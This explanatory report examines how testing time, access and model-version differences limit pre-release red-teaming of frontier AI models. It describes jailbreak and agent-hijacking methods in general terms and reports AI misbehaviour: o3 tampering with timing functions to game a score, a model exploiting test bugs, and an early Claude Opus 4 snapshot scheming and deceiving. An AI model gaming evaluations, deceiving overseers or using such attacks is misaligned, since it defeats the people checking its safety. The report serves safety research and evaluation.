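# How time, access and model-version limits affect red-teaming of frontier AI models before release

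## What is pre-deployment red-teaming, and what needs explaining?

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately attacking it, or the measures that protect it, to find failures before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy. A 2023 US executive order described AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) use the term in roughly that sense. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers for its frontier releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

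Much of red-teaming is a search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer prohibits, such as instructions for making a weapon. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it works on many prohibited requests without a redesign for each one, so whoever has it can keep using it. Developers defend against both with safeguards, which here means everything that blocks prohibited help: refusals the model learns in training, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitors that watch for misuse, and action against users' accounts. Red-teamers also find failures nobody had thought to look for. For example, when they tested the speech mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

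### From training to release

Testing starts well before a model is finished. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots. The earliest ones refuse few or no requests and are awkward to use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages after that. In the research stage, staff train and test the model inside sealed computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

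Outside testers come in while the model is still changing. For o3, a reasoning model of 2025, OpenAI gave them both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, as the company stated in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). A red-teaming campaign then runs in four steps, on the account of Ahmad and colleagues:

1. The company decides which risks matter most for this model and picks people who know about them.
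2. It chooses the version of the model that they will attack.
3. It gives them an interface, instructions and a format for writing up what they find.
4. It sorts the findings and turns some of them into automated tests.

The instructions in the third step contain the task brief, which sets out what testers should look for, including the prohibited requests and the criteria for success. Some briefs leave testers free to explore, while others fix the topics and the imagined attacker in advance. The fourth step takes judgement, because staff have to decide whether an existing policy covers each troubling output, and write a new policy or change the model's intended behaviour if none does. With DALL-E 3, staff used the red-teamers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 generate many more like them, and used a classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote the offending requests.

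Meanwhile, the company adjusts the safeguards. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of testing and fixes that continues until the developer decides whether to release the model. The adjustments can go in more than one direction. OpenAI changed the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse, according to a line from its safety report quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the commentator Zvi.

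That safety report is called a system card, and the developer publishes it with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers static and multi-turn jailbreak tests, prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), false statements, deceptive behaviour and dangerous capabilities, among other topics. It has separate sections on evaluations by outside organisations.

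The developer then releases the model to the public in what we can call its final configuration, the exact combination of model, safeguards and system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation). Ahmad and colleagues warn that models often change in production, so a finding may no longer describe the product a few months later.

### Who does the testing

Company staff do much of the red-teaming. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all run in-house evaluations before and after release. Google DeepMind also has specialist teams that attack its Gemini models by hand, alongside automated tests. Staff see a model before outsiders do, and they can work where legal or intellectual property questions would keep outsiders away.

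The outsiders include individual specialists in fields such as law, medicine or chemistry, as well as private firms, government bodies and independent research organisations. Gray Swan, a private firm, runs public competitions in which people try to break models, and uses the attacks in its own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was founded in 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Of the independent research organisations, METR and Apollo Research appear most often in OpenAI's reports. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long and complex a task a model can carry out alone. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model pursues aims it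 hides from the people in charge of it. OpenAI reported to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that both had tested its o1 model on these questions.

Most of this work is not red-teaming in the strict sense. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three forms of third-party assessment and treats red-teaming as separate from them.

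In the first form, independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to investigate an open question about what a model can do. For GPT-5, these questions included long autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. OpenAI supplied early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering.

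In a methodology review, outsiders criticise the company's own tests instead of running new ones. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The company had retrained gpt-oss adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious owner could make it. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the computing infrastructure to repeat such work, so reviewers instead spent several weeks examining the method and results. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response.

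The remaining form is probing by subject-matter experts. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave specialists a helpful-only model, a variant with refusals removed. The specialists tried their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice and how much it would help someone with their own expertise.

In this scheme, red-teaming means stress-testing particular safeguards and collecting data for later evaluations. A year earlier, Ahmad and colleagues, also writing for OpenAI, used the term more broadly to include discovering new capabilities and risks. Because the meaning has shifted even within one company, a published count of "red-teaming hours" could include much work that did not test safeguards.

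### Capability evaluations and safeguard tests

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, while a safeguard test checks whether the measures meant to block prohibited help work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats claims about capabilities and safeguards as distinct and calls for different set-ups to test them. Much confusion about testing before release comes from failing to distinguish the two.

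UK AISI's work on a simulated company network called Zero Energy is a clear example of a capability evaluation. The institute spent five months building the network and did not plant a way in, to see whether a model could find one alone. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, so UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment.

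Switching them off is the right choice for that purpose, because a model that refuses a hacking task scores badly on it whether or not it has the skill, and the evaluator wants to measure the skill. Drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or tuning is called elicitation. It takes time and computing power, and too little of either makes a model look weaker than it is. In an earlier UK AISI test that OpenAI cites, a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process raised performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest amount tested.

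UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 is an example of a safeguard test. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious cyber requests, and the institute's expert red-teamers looked for a way to get the model to answer them. They found a universal jailbreak that worked across the requests, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns. They built a custom harness, the software that feeds a model its prompts and tools, so that the same attack pattern carried over from one request to the next. The safeguards had to be on because they were what was being tested. Too little time has the opposite effect in this kind of test, making the product look safer than it is.

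Many of the published complaints about short access come from people who evaluate capabilities, not from those who attack safeguards. SecureBio, which disclosed that it got only a few working days with OpenAI's Astra, measures what models can do in biology. Palisade Research, whose head of policy told NPR that evaluators do not get enough time, also studies capabilities. After a release, by contrast, outsiders mostly publish jailbreaks. The complaints are good evidence about how companies treat outside evaluators in general, but weaker evidence about the people who attacked the safeguards, who may have had a different timetable, model version and agreement.

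### The puzzle

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A company spokesperson told the trade publication SC Media that the model had first undergone about 5,000 hours of internal and external red-teaming. Within a day of the release, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it and obtained detailed instructions for explosive devices. Something similar reportedly happened in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had guardrails against use in cyberattacks. The security technologist Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had got past the restriction within days, but he gave no details of the attack and cited no confirmation from Anthropic.

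How can thousands of hours of expert attack leave something that strangers find in a day?

Readers can't tell from an hour count which requests the testers tried or which version of the model they tried them on. Some jailbreaks also matter more than others. UK AISI notes that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since the answer can be wrong or useless to a novice. A model does not have to resist every attack to be released. UK AISI reported in the same publication that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and companies still released models. A company that releases a model after red-teaming has concluded that its fixes and remaining safeguards are good enough, which is a much weaker claim than that no attack can succeed.

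Still, developers present red-teaming as a reason for confidence, and the speed of the public attacks needs explaining. There are three main possible explanations, and all of them could contribute to a single jailbreak.

### Three candidate explanations

One explanation for weaknesses found only after release is that the testers worked under poor conditions. "Testing conditions" here means the time, model version, access and task brief that testers are given. A team may have had days when it needed weeks. It may have tested a checkpoint whose safeguards were unfinished. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a model with partial safeguards does not represent the safety of the intended product, and that even a late pre-release version may lack policy enforcement or the systems that detect and respond to misuse. The team's access may also have been too limited. Black-box testers see only the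 model's outputs, grey-box testers also see some internal signals or policies, and white-box testers see the weights and activations (the internal values the model computes as it runs). The brief may have left out the kind of request that outsiders later tried. If this explanation is right, capable people with the final configuration, more time and a wider brief would have found the weaknesses while the company could still act.

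The second explanation is that red-teamers cannot search every possible input. They try inputs one at a time, and each attempt gives direct information about that input but only a hint about similar ones. A user can phrase a request in any language, put it inside any story, spread it over many turns or hide it in a file. Even when each attempt is unlikely to work, an attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a jailbreak attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4%. If attempts were independent (real ones are not quite), an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 76% chance of at least one success. Release also exposes the model to far more people than any testing programme could hire, and the developer has to block every attack they try. If this explanation is right, better testing conditions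 would help testers find more weaknesses but would never show that none remained.

The last candidate is incomplete repair, which means fixing the particular attack that testers reported while similar attacks still work. Before the release of DALL-E 2, red-teamers found that "visual synonyms" could get past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a repair covers only the reported prompts or the whole family they belong to. Sometimes a known vulnerability isn't fixed at all. When UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, its expert needed only 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards, because a publicly known vulnerability still worked. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than 7 hours and a new universal jailbreak. Later training can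 also undo repairs by changing how a model responds, which may explain the loss of jailbreak resistance that OpenAI saw in GPT-6.2. If incomplete repair is the main cause, extra weeks of testing would mostly add to the list of reported attacks, and the public would keep finding similar ones until developers learned to fix whole families at once.

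## How much time do testers get before release?

Outside evaluators may get no access before release, less than a week, or more than 20 business days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give this range in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and add that evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks, although some recent evaluations ran longer.

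It is harder to find out how long individual testers had. Under the sample contract terms OpenAI has published, testers must keep the terms of their agreement confidential and submit their research for the company's approval before publishing it. Most of the known figures therefore come from system cards, where developers sometimes give a number of days, or from journalists citing anonymous sources. These accounts can seem to conflict when they describe different tests of the same model.

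### GPT-4o in 2024

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had hurried the safety tests of GPT-4o, finishing them in a single week. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for checking whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as biological or cyber attacks. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to finish the new tests in time for a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

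OpenAI did not dispute that testing took a week. A member of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that this had been enough time to complete the tests. He admitted that the schedule had been tight and said the company was rethinking the whole procedure. He said the team had started rehearsing the evaluations a few weeks before the launch so that it could begin as soon as the model arrived, and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier iteration of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

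A week of testing on those terms involves much more than a week of work. But the team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them. Even when evaluators rehearse a test in advance, the analysis can't start until the results are in. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

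The week covered evaluations of dangerous capabilities, while the outside red-teamers had a different timetable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 of them, speaking a total of 45 languages, tested successive snapshots of the model from early March to late June 2024. That gave them roughly two months before the launch and more than a month after it. A forum commentary on the card, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, describes METR's and Apollo Research's evaluations as post-deployment, so the two groups apparently got no testing time before the launch.

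### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the Financial Times that they had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, 11 April 2025). Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a security company's summary of the article, adds that people who tested GPT-4 had six months with it before its release in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some evaluators now had less than a week. One person who was testing o3 at the time said that OpenAI had been more thorough when the technology mattered less.

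The informants complained about a lack of resources as well as time. Some tests for biological misuse require custom datasets, outside experts and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on specialised material to see how dangerous it could become. According to the newspaper's account, as reported in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models.

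In reply, OpenAI defended the quality of its tests more than the number of days testers had. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also said that automated testing had saved time and that the checkpoints its testers saw were nearly identical to the released models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework.

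Eight people gave similar accounts, which is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI had shortened its testing windows. Their accounts are weaker evidence about the time given for jailbreak testing, because the published summaries don't show how many of the eight were attacking safeguards. Only one model is reported to have had a six-month window, so that figure doesn't establish that long windows were ever the norm.

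The system cards allow a partial check, because they give figures for one named tester, METR. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that METR had an earlier checkpoint of the model for 7 days. The card for o3 and o4-mini reports that METR worked on earlier checkpoints of the two models over 15 days. At least one outside group therefore had longer with o3 than some of the newspaper's sources did, although it had to divide the time between two models. UK AISI also had early access to measure capabilities and test an early version of the safeguards, but OpenAI did not say how many days that work took.

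Like OpenAI, Anthropic has given testers little time. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

### Windows in 2026

Those figures are now out of date, and OpenAI has withdrawn o3 and o4-mini from production. The US government was involved with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models well before their launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported on 26 June that the company had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for the past month. That month included meetings between Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the White House, so it shouldn't all be counted as testing. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company spent "multiple weeks" finding weaknesses and strengthening its protections.

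OpenAI then released the models in two steps. At first only about 20 companies could use them, each with the government's approval, and the broader release would follow unless the additional testing period raised concerns. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. A staged release gives a developer some extra testing time while few people can use the model, but it only partly replaces a longer testing window, because the first customers have their own work to do and may not attack the model at all.

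Even when the government gets a long testing period, other testers may not. SecureBio had only a few working days with OpenAI's Astra. Comparable figures from 2026 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic are scarce, as are figures for how long UK AISI and US CAISI spend on each model.

The table lists the windows for which there is at least a rough length.

| Model | Tester | Time with the model | What the test concerned | Source |
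|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Unnamed testers | 6 months | Capability, at least in part | Jikguard, summarising the Financial Times |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | OpenAI's preparedness team | 1 week | Capability | Sun Journal |
| GPT-4o | More than 100 outside red-teamers | Early March to late June, about 2 months of it before launch | Red-teaming at several stages of safeguard development | OpenAI |
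| GPT-4o | METR and Apollo | None before launch | Capability and scheming | *GPT-4o System Card*, forum commentary |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | Capability | OpenAI |
| o3 (April 2025) | Unnamed staff and outside testers | Days, sometimes under a week | Not clearly separated | City AM, summarising the Financial Times |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days | Capability | OpenAI |
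| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo and UK AISI | Under a week | Not specified | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | US government | About a month of previews, including meetings | Not specified | Axios |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | "Multiple weeks" | Safeguards | OpenAI |
| Astra (2026) | SecureBio | A few working days | Capability | SecureBio's own disclosure |

Every short testing window with a clear purpose was for a capability evaluation. The two campaigns that clearly involved attacks on safeguards lasted weeks or months. This pattern could be an accident, since there are so few entries and companies decide what to publish. Still, METR's seven days with GPT-4.5 were for a capability evaluation, so they don't explain a jailbreak.

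### What testers do with more time

Charnock and colleagues explain that a longer window lets evaluators design methods for the particular model, debug them and run them again. The work has several stages, and a team that runs out of time usually has to drop the later ones.

Testers begin by learning how the model behaves, because its scores can mislead them until they do. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. OpenAI reports that METR detected so much of this behaviour that it did not consider the result a robust measurement. The estimate depended heavily on how the evaluators detected such behaviour and whether they counted those attempts as successes or failures, a decision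 that requires someone to look at what the model did.

Next, testers adapt their tools. During its week with GPT-4.5, METR ran what OpenAI calls "quick experiments", using a scaffold (another name for a harness) optimised for a different model, o1. The results fell between those of GPT-4o and o1, in line with OpenAI's own benchmarks, so they were probably about right. But OpenAI cautions in the same card that other scaffolding, longer runs or further tuning could bring out behaviour that neither its own staff nor outside testers had seen. Testers who attack safeguards also have to build tools, such as the harness that let UK AISI carry one attack on GPT-5.5 from request to request.

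Evaluators then repeat the runs, because a model can behave differently each time it attempts a task. In one of METR's tests, o3 had to make a piece of graphics-chip code run faster. In 5 of 24 runs it successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. If a model does something in only 1% of attempts, evaluators have about a 21% chance of seeing it at least once in 24 runs, and they need about 300 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Some attempts are also slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to UK AISI's simulated network took more than five hours. Evaluators can run attempts in parallel if the developer allows them enough requests.

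Finally, testers check the repairs. After they report a weakness, the developer reproduces it and changes the safeguards. The testers then attack again to see whether the change stops more than the exact prompts they reported. This is the most direct check for an incomplete repair, but it comes last, when a short testing window leaves the least time for it.

Developers can sometimes fix vulnerabilities quickly. US CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks for its user. In certain conditions, they let an attacker take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's attack, which combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, succeeded about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. But if a team finds a universal jailbreak on the fourth day of a five-day window and the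 developer needs a day to fix it, the team has no time left for a second attack.

Sometimes the outside retest doesn't happen. OpenAI said it had dealt with the weakness in GPT-5.5, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. UK AISI could not verify this itself, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). More time might have helped, but only if the institute also had a working copy of the final configuration.

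### Why a missed capability is not a missed jailbreak

Short windows probably make evaluators underestimate what a model can do. GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that they found concerning capabilities only after two months, according to an account republished by Jikguard. A team given only the time that o3's testers described would have stopped long before then. More time can also correct the opposite error. Charnock and colleagues expect repeated tests and fuller context to prevent some overestimates of danger.

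None of this directly shows that testers missed a jailbreak, since capability evaluators often work with the safeguards switched off. But their results can affect which safeguards a model gets, because OpenAI decides how much protection a model needs partly on the basis of its measured capabilities. It judged that o3 and o4-mini did not reach the "High" threshold in any of the three risk categories it tracks. It treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and gave each one safeguards suited to its capabilities. If a rushed evaluation places a model below a threshold it has really crossed, the company may release it with lighter safeguards than it needs, and a jailbreak that would have been nearly harmless on a weaker model could give an attacker real help.

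Extra time may help quite differently with eliciting a capability and finding a jailbreak. Both involve trying many prompts and tools, so a team with too little time for one would probably have too little for the other. But a capability evaluator wants the model's best performance across a whole set of tasks, whereas an attacker may need only one method that works. A week is plenty if that method is easy to find, and an extra month may make little difference if it is very unusual.

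### The case for short windows

Longer testing takes up the time of developers' employees, who have to oversee outside evaluators, and it can disrupt a release schedule, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. The Financial Times' sources thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep its lead over competitors. A company that delays a release while its competitors don't may lose customers to a rival that has tested less, in which case the delay may not have made the public safer.

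Delaying a release can also reduce safety. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and repairing software vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access gives defenders a chance to strengthen their systems, and that this chance may shrink as models get better at attacking. By that reasoning, each extra month before release gives defenders a month less to prepare. However, OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the argument holds only while models favour defence, which a developer can establish only by testing them.

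A stronger argument is that calendar days are a poor measure of effort. GPT-4o's evaluators had rehearsed for weeks. Testers who return for each new model already have their tasks and software and know whom to contact at the company. UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent over repeated rounds of testing, and Burges Salmon attributes the more sophisticated discoveries and faster repairs partly to sustained engagement. Charnock and colleagues suggest saving time by following standard protocols, which would shorten negotiations, and by appointing one person at the company to coordinate the evaluation.

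Testers can also do more in a short window by checking the developer's results instead of producing all of their own. OpenAI gave METR part of its internal results for GPT-4.5, which made METR's findings more robust, and METR considers this approach promising. But outsiders who start from the company's results may overlook the same things the company did.

Automated testing lets a developer with enough computing power do more searching in fewer days, and it is the defence that OpenAI has developed furthest since 2025. Before releasing GPT-5.6, the company used the equivalent of over 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That much computing would take 1,000 of these chips about 29 days, or 10,000 of them about three. No group of people could try as many prompts in that time. OpenAI planned to continue the search after release.

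The value of automated testing depends on whether the attacker adapts to the new model. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused prompts from earlier red-teaming campaigns instead of having people attack the model afresh. It said the tests were still informative because existing models did badly on them. On one set, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers 51% of the time, compared with 26% for o3-mini. OpenAI was not surprised by o3-mini's low score, because red-teamers had developed the prompts against that model alone. For the same reason, GPT-4.5's score is a poor guide to how it would do against attackers who had spent the same effort on it. Reusing old attacks saves time and allows comparison between models, but it can make the newest model look safer than it is. A human or automated attacker that learns from the new model's responses avoids much of this problem.

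In the account that Jikguard republished, Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, agreed that testers need more time but thought it even more important to let more people test. In his view, only a broad community of users, academics, journalists and well-meaning hackers could cover the range of flaws, expertise and languages involved. He suggested that companies pay rewards for reported flaws, open red-teaming to a wider range of people and give those people legal protection.

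## Is the version that testers see the one the public gets?

The version that testers see is often not exactly the one the public gets. In its system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI warned that the production model's scores might vary slightly with system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. After a test, developers can change the model's weights, its system prompt, the classifiers, and the rest of the product, including tools, settings and action against accounts.

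These changes can skew test results in either direction. If testers attack a version whose safeguards are missing or unfinished, the product looks less safe than it is. If the developer changes something after the test, the change can open an untested gap, and the product looks safer than it is. Capability evaluations can also understate the danger, because an early checkpoint may be less capable than the finished model.

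Ahmad and colleagues advise companies to choose the version according to what they want to learn. They compare four options.

| Version given to testers | What it is useful for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot without safeguards | A first look at new capabilities, which can guide later training | It is harder to use and may not show everything the model can do |
| Pre-release model with some safeguards | Testing trained refusals, and abilities added by later training | It does not represent the safety of the intended product |
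| Pre-release model with safeguards in the model and around it | Testing some of the safeguards around the model | It may lack policy enforcement and the systems that detect misuse |
| Released product | Testing everything together | Users already have access |

None of these options gives testers the complete product while the company can still hold it back. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that findings from an early version can be obsolete before anyone acts on them. A team that spends a week breaking safeguards the developer was about to replace has a week less to test the new ones, even if all its findings are correct. Testers can therefore miss weaknesses in the product that are found after release, even when the early version was easier to attack.

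### The weights

A model gets most of its general knowledge from pretraining on a huge body of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, including which requests it refuses, and may still be under way when outside testers start.

The best-known dispute over this question concerns o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, external red-teaming ran on a near-final checkpoint while other tests ran on the 5 December release, and the company judged that the earlier results still applied. Readers did not learn this at first, but some noticed that o1 did worse than its preview version on several of OpenAI's benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon then explained that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which did not follow instructions as well as the release. Zvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not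 About o1*, objected that the card was supposed to establish whether o1 had dangerous capabilities, yet it described a substantially weaker model without saying so. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had no substantive answer two days later.

Zvi's title overstates the problem, since some of the tests did use the release, but his main objection is sound. Roon defended the preparedness evaluations by saying they were meant more to certify that a model is not dangerous than to show off its abilities. Results from a weaker checkpoint are poor evidence that the release is safe, because the release might succeed at a dangerous task that the checkpoint failed. A checkpoint that follows instructions badly would also produce more spurious failures. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw from o1 were probably spurious, for example because the model did not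 use its tools correctly.

The change's effect on o1's safeguards is harder to know, and only tests on the released version can determine it. A model that follows instructions more reliably might keep to its safety rules better, or it might follow an attacker's elaborate instructions better.

UK AISI has compared the capabilities of two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to a small group of users in 2026. The first one tested completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. If the two were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. But the newer checkpoint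 was also the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, behaved worse than the final version. Apollo tested the snapshot and found that it schemed and deceived at very high rates when deception would help it reach a goal. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it even inside the company, according to the system card, as quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo had found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied.

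Anthropic replied that it had seen similar behavior internally. It thought the results came largely, though not entirely, from the snapshot's tendency to defer to harmful instructions in its system prompt, a fault it had not yet fixed. Anthropic has also acknowledged that early versions occasionally agreed to requests such as planning terrorist attacks when given certain instructions, and said that further rounds of training had largely resolved the problem. Apollo's result was therefore too harsh as a description of the released product, but it was a timely warning during development.

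The difference between versions doesn't fully explain this case, because Anthropic and Apollo also ran different tests. Anthropic tested the model repeatedly during fine-tuning, and its card, as quoted by Gruber (2025), reports that none of the snapshots it tested showed significant signs of systematic deception. Apollo used its own scenarios and reached a much more alarming view of an early snapshot. Readers need to know which tests and which checkpoints each team used before attributing the disagreement to either factor.

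Some published results combine tests of several versions of a model. When outside red-teamers tested how o3 and o4-mini handled images, OpenAI gave them several near-final checkpoints during the work and pooled the results. The red-teamers saw anonymous answers from the new models, o1 and GPT-4o side by side and picked the least safe one. The pooled scores suggest that o3 and o4-mini were generally safer than o1, but they can't show whether safety improved or worsened between the first checkpoint and the last.

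The gap is largest when a company tests an older model instead of the new one, as OpenAI reportedly did when it fine-tuned models to test for biological misuse. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini mentioned only that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, and gave no results for newer models.

Weights can also change after release. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, wrote in a June 2025 comment recorded by Willison (2025) that the company never silently changes a model in its API, the interface through which other businesses use its models. If OpenAI changed a model, he wrote, it would give the new one a new name. He made an exception for chatgpt-4o-latest. This policy helps outsiders repeat a test, but Sanders was talking about models, so the policy doesn't obviously extend to classifiers or to the rest of ChatGPT.

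### The system prompt

A test without the final system message can leave out part of the product's protection. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), when GPT-5.5 operates a computer for someone, it is supposed to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions such as financial transactions. OpenAI puts the rules for this in the system message in both ChatGPT and the API, partly so that it can update them quickly. Testers working without that message might see a more reckless model than the public gets, while those with an old version might miss a fault in the new one.

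The effect of leaving out the system prompt during testing depends on how reliably the model would follow it. In OpenAI's tests, o1 followed the system message over a conflicting developer message 80% of the time. At that rate, a safety rule in the system prompt gives only partial protection.

The final system prompt can also expose weaknesses that a test without it would miss, because it may describe tools or grant permissions that an attacker can exploit. Businesses that build on the API add their own instructions, and OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that businesses could use these to get around the model's guardrails if the model handled them badly. OpenAI trained the models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. Even so, the public uses the model under thousands of different sets of instructions, and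 red-teamers can test only some of them.

Developers don't always report which system prompt outside testers had. In its account of third-party tests on o3, OpenAI says that assessors had early checkpoints and launch candidates but doesn't mention the system prompt. It also doesn't mention the prompt for the version of GPT-5.5 that Apollo tested, which it calls "a representative checkpoint of the final model". These omissions are significant because Apollo's results for Claude Opus 4 seem to have depended heavily on system prompts.

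### The classifiers

Classifiers are separate from the model, so a developer can replace them without changing the weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it added classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections that Anthropic's policy requires for models above a certain level of danger.

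Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) relies partly on large red-teaming exercises, including a public challenge, that used earlier classifiers Anthropic did not deploy. The deployed classifiers are smaller, and Anthropic set a lower target for the share of innocent requests they block by mistake. Both changes make the product cheaper or more pleasant to use, but they could also weaken its safeguards. A smaller classifier may recognise fewer disguised requests, and one that avoids false alarms may let more borderline requests through. Anthropic acknowledged that the deployed system might be less robust than the earlier results implied.

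Anthropic ran automated tests on release candidates. In one test, it replayed attacks from a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) on an early version of the classifiers, using only attacks that had drawn out at least half of the detail a helpful-only model would give. The older system blocked 93.1% of them and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. In another test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions to make about 10,000 examples, and the release candidate blocked 99.7% of them.

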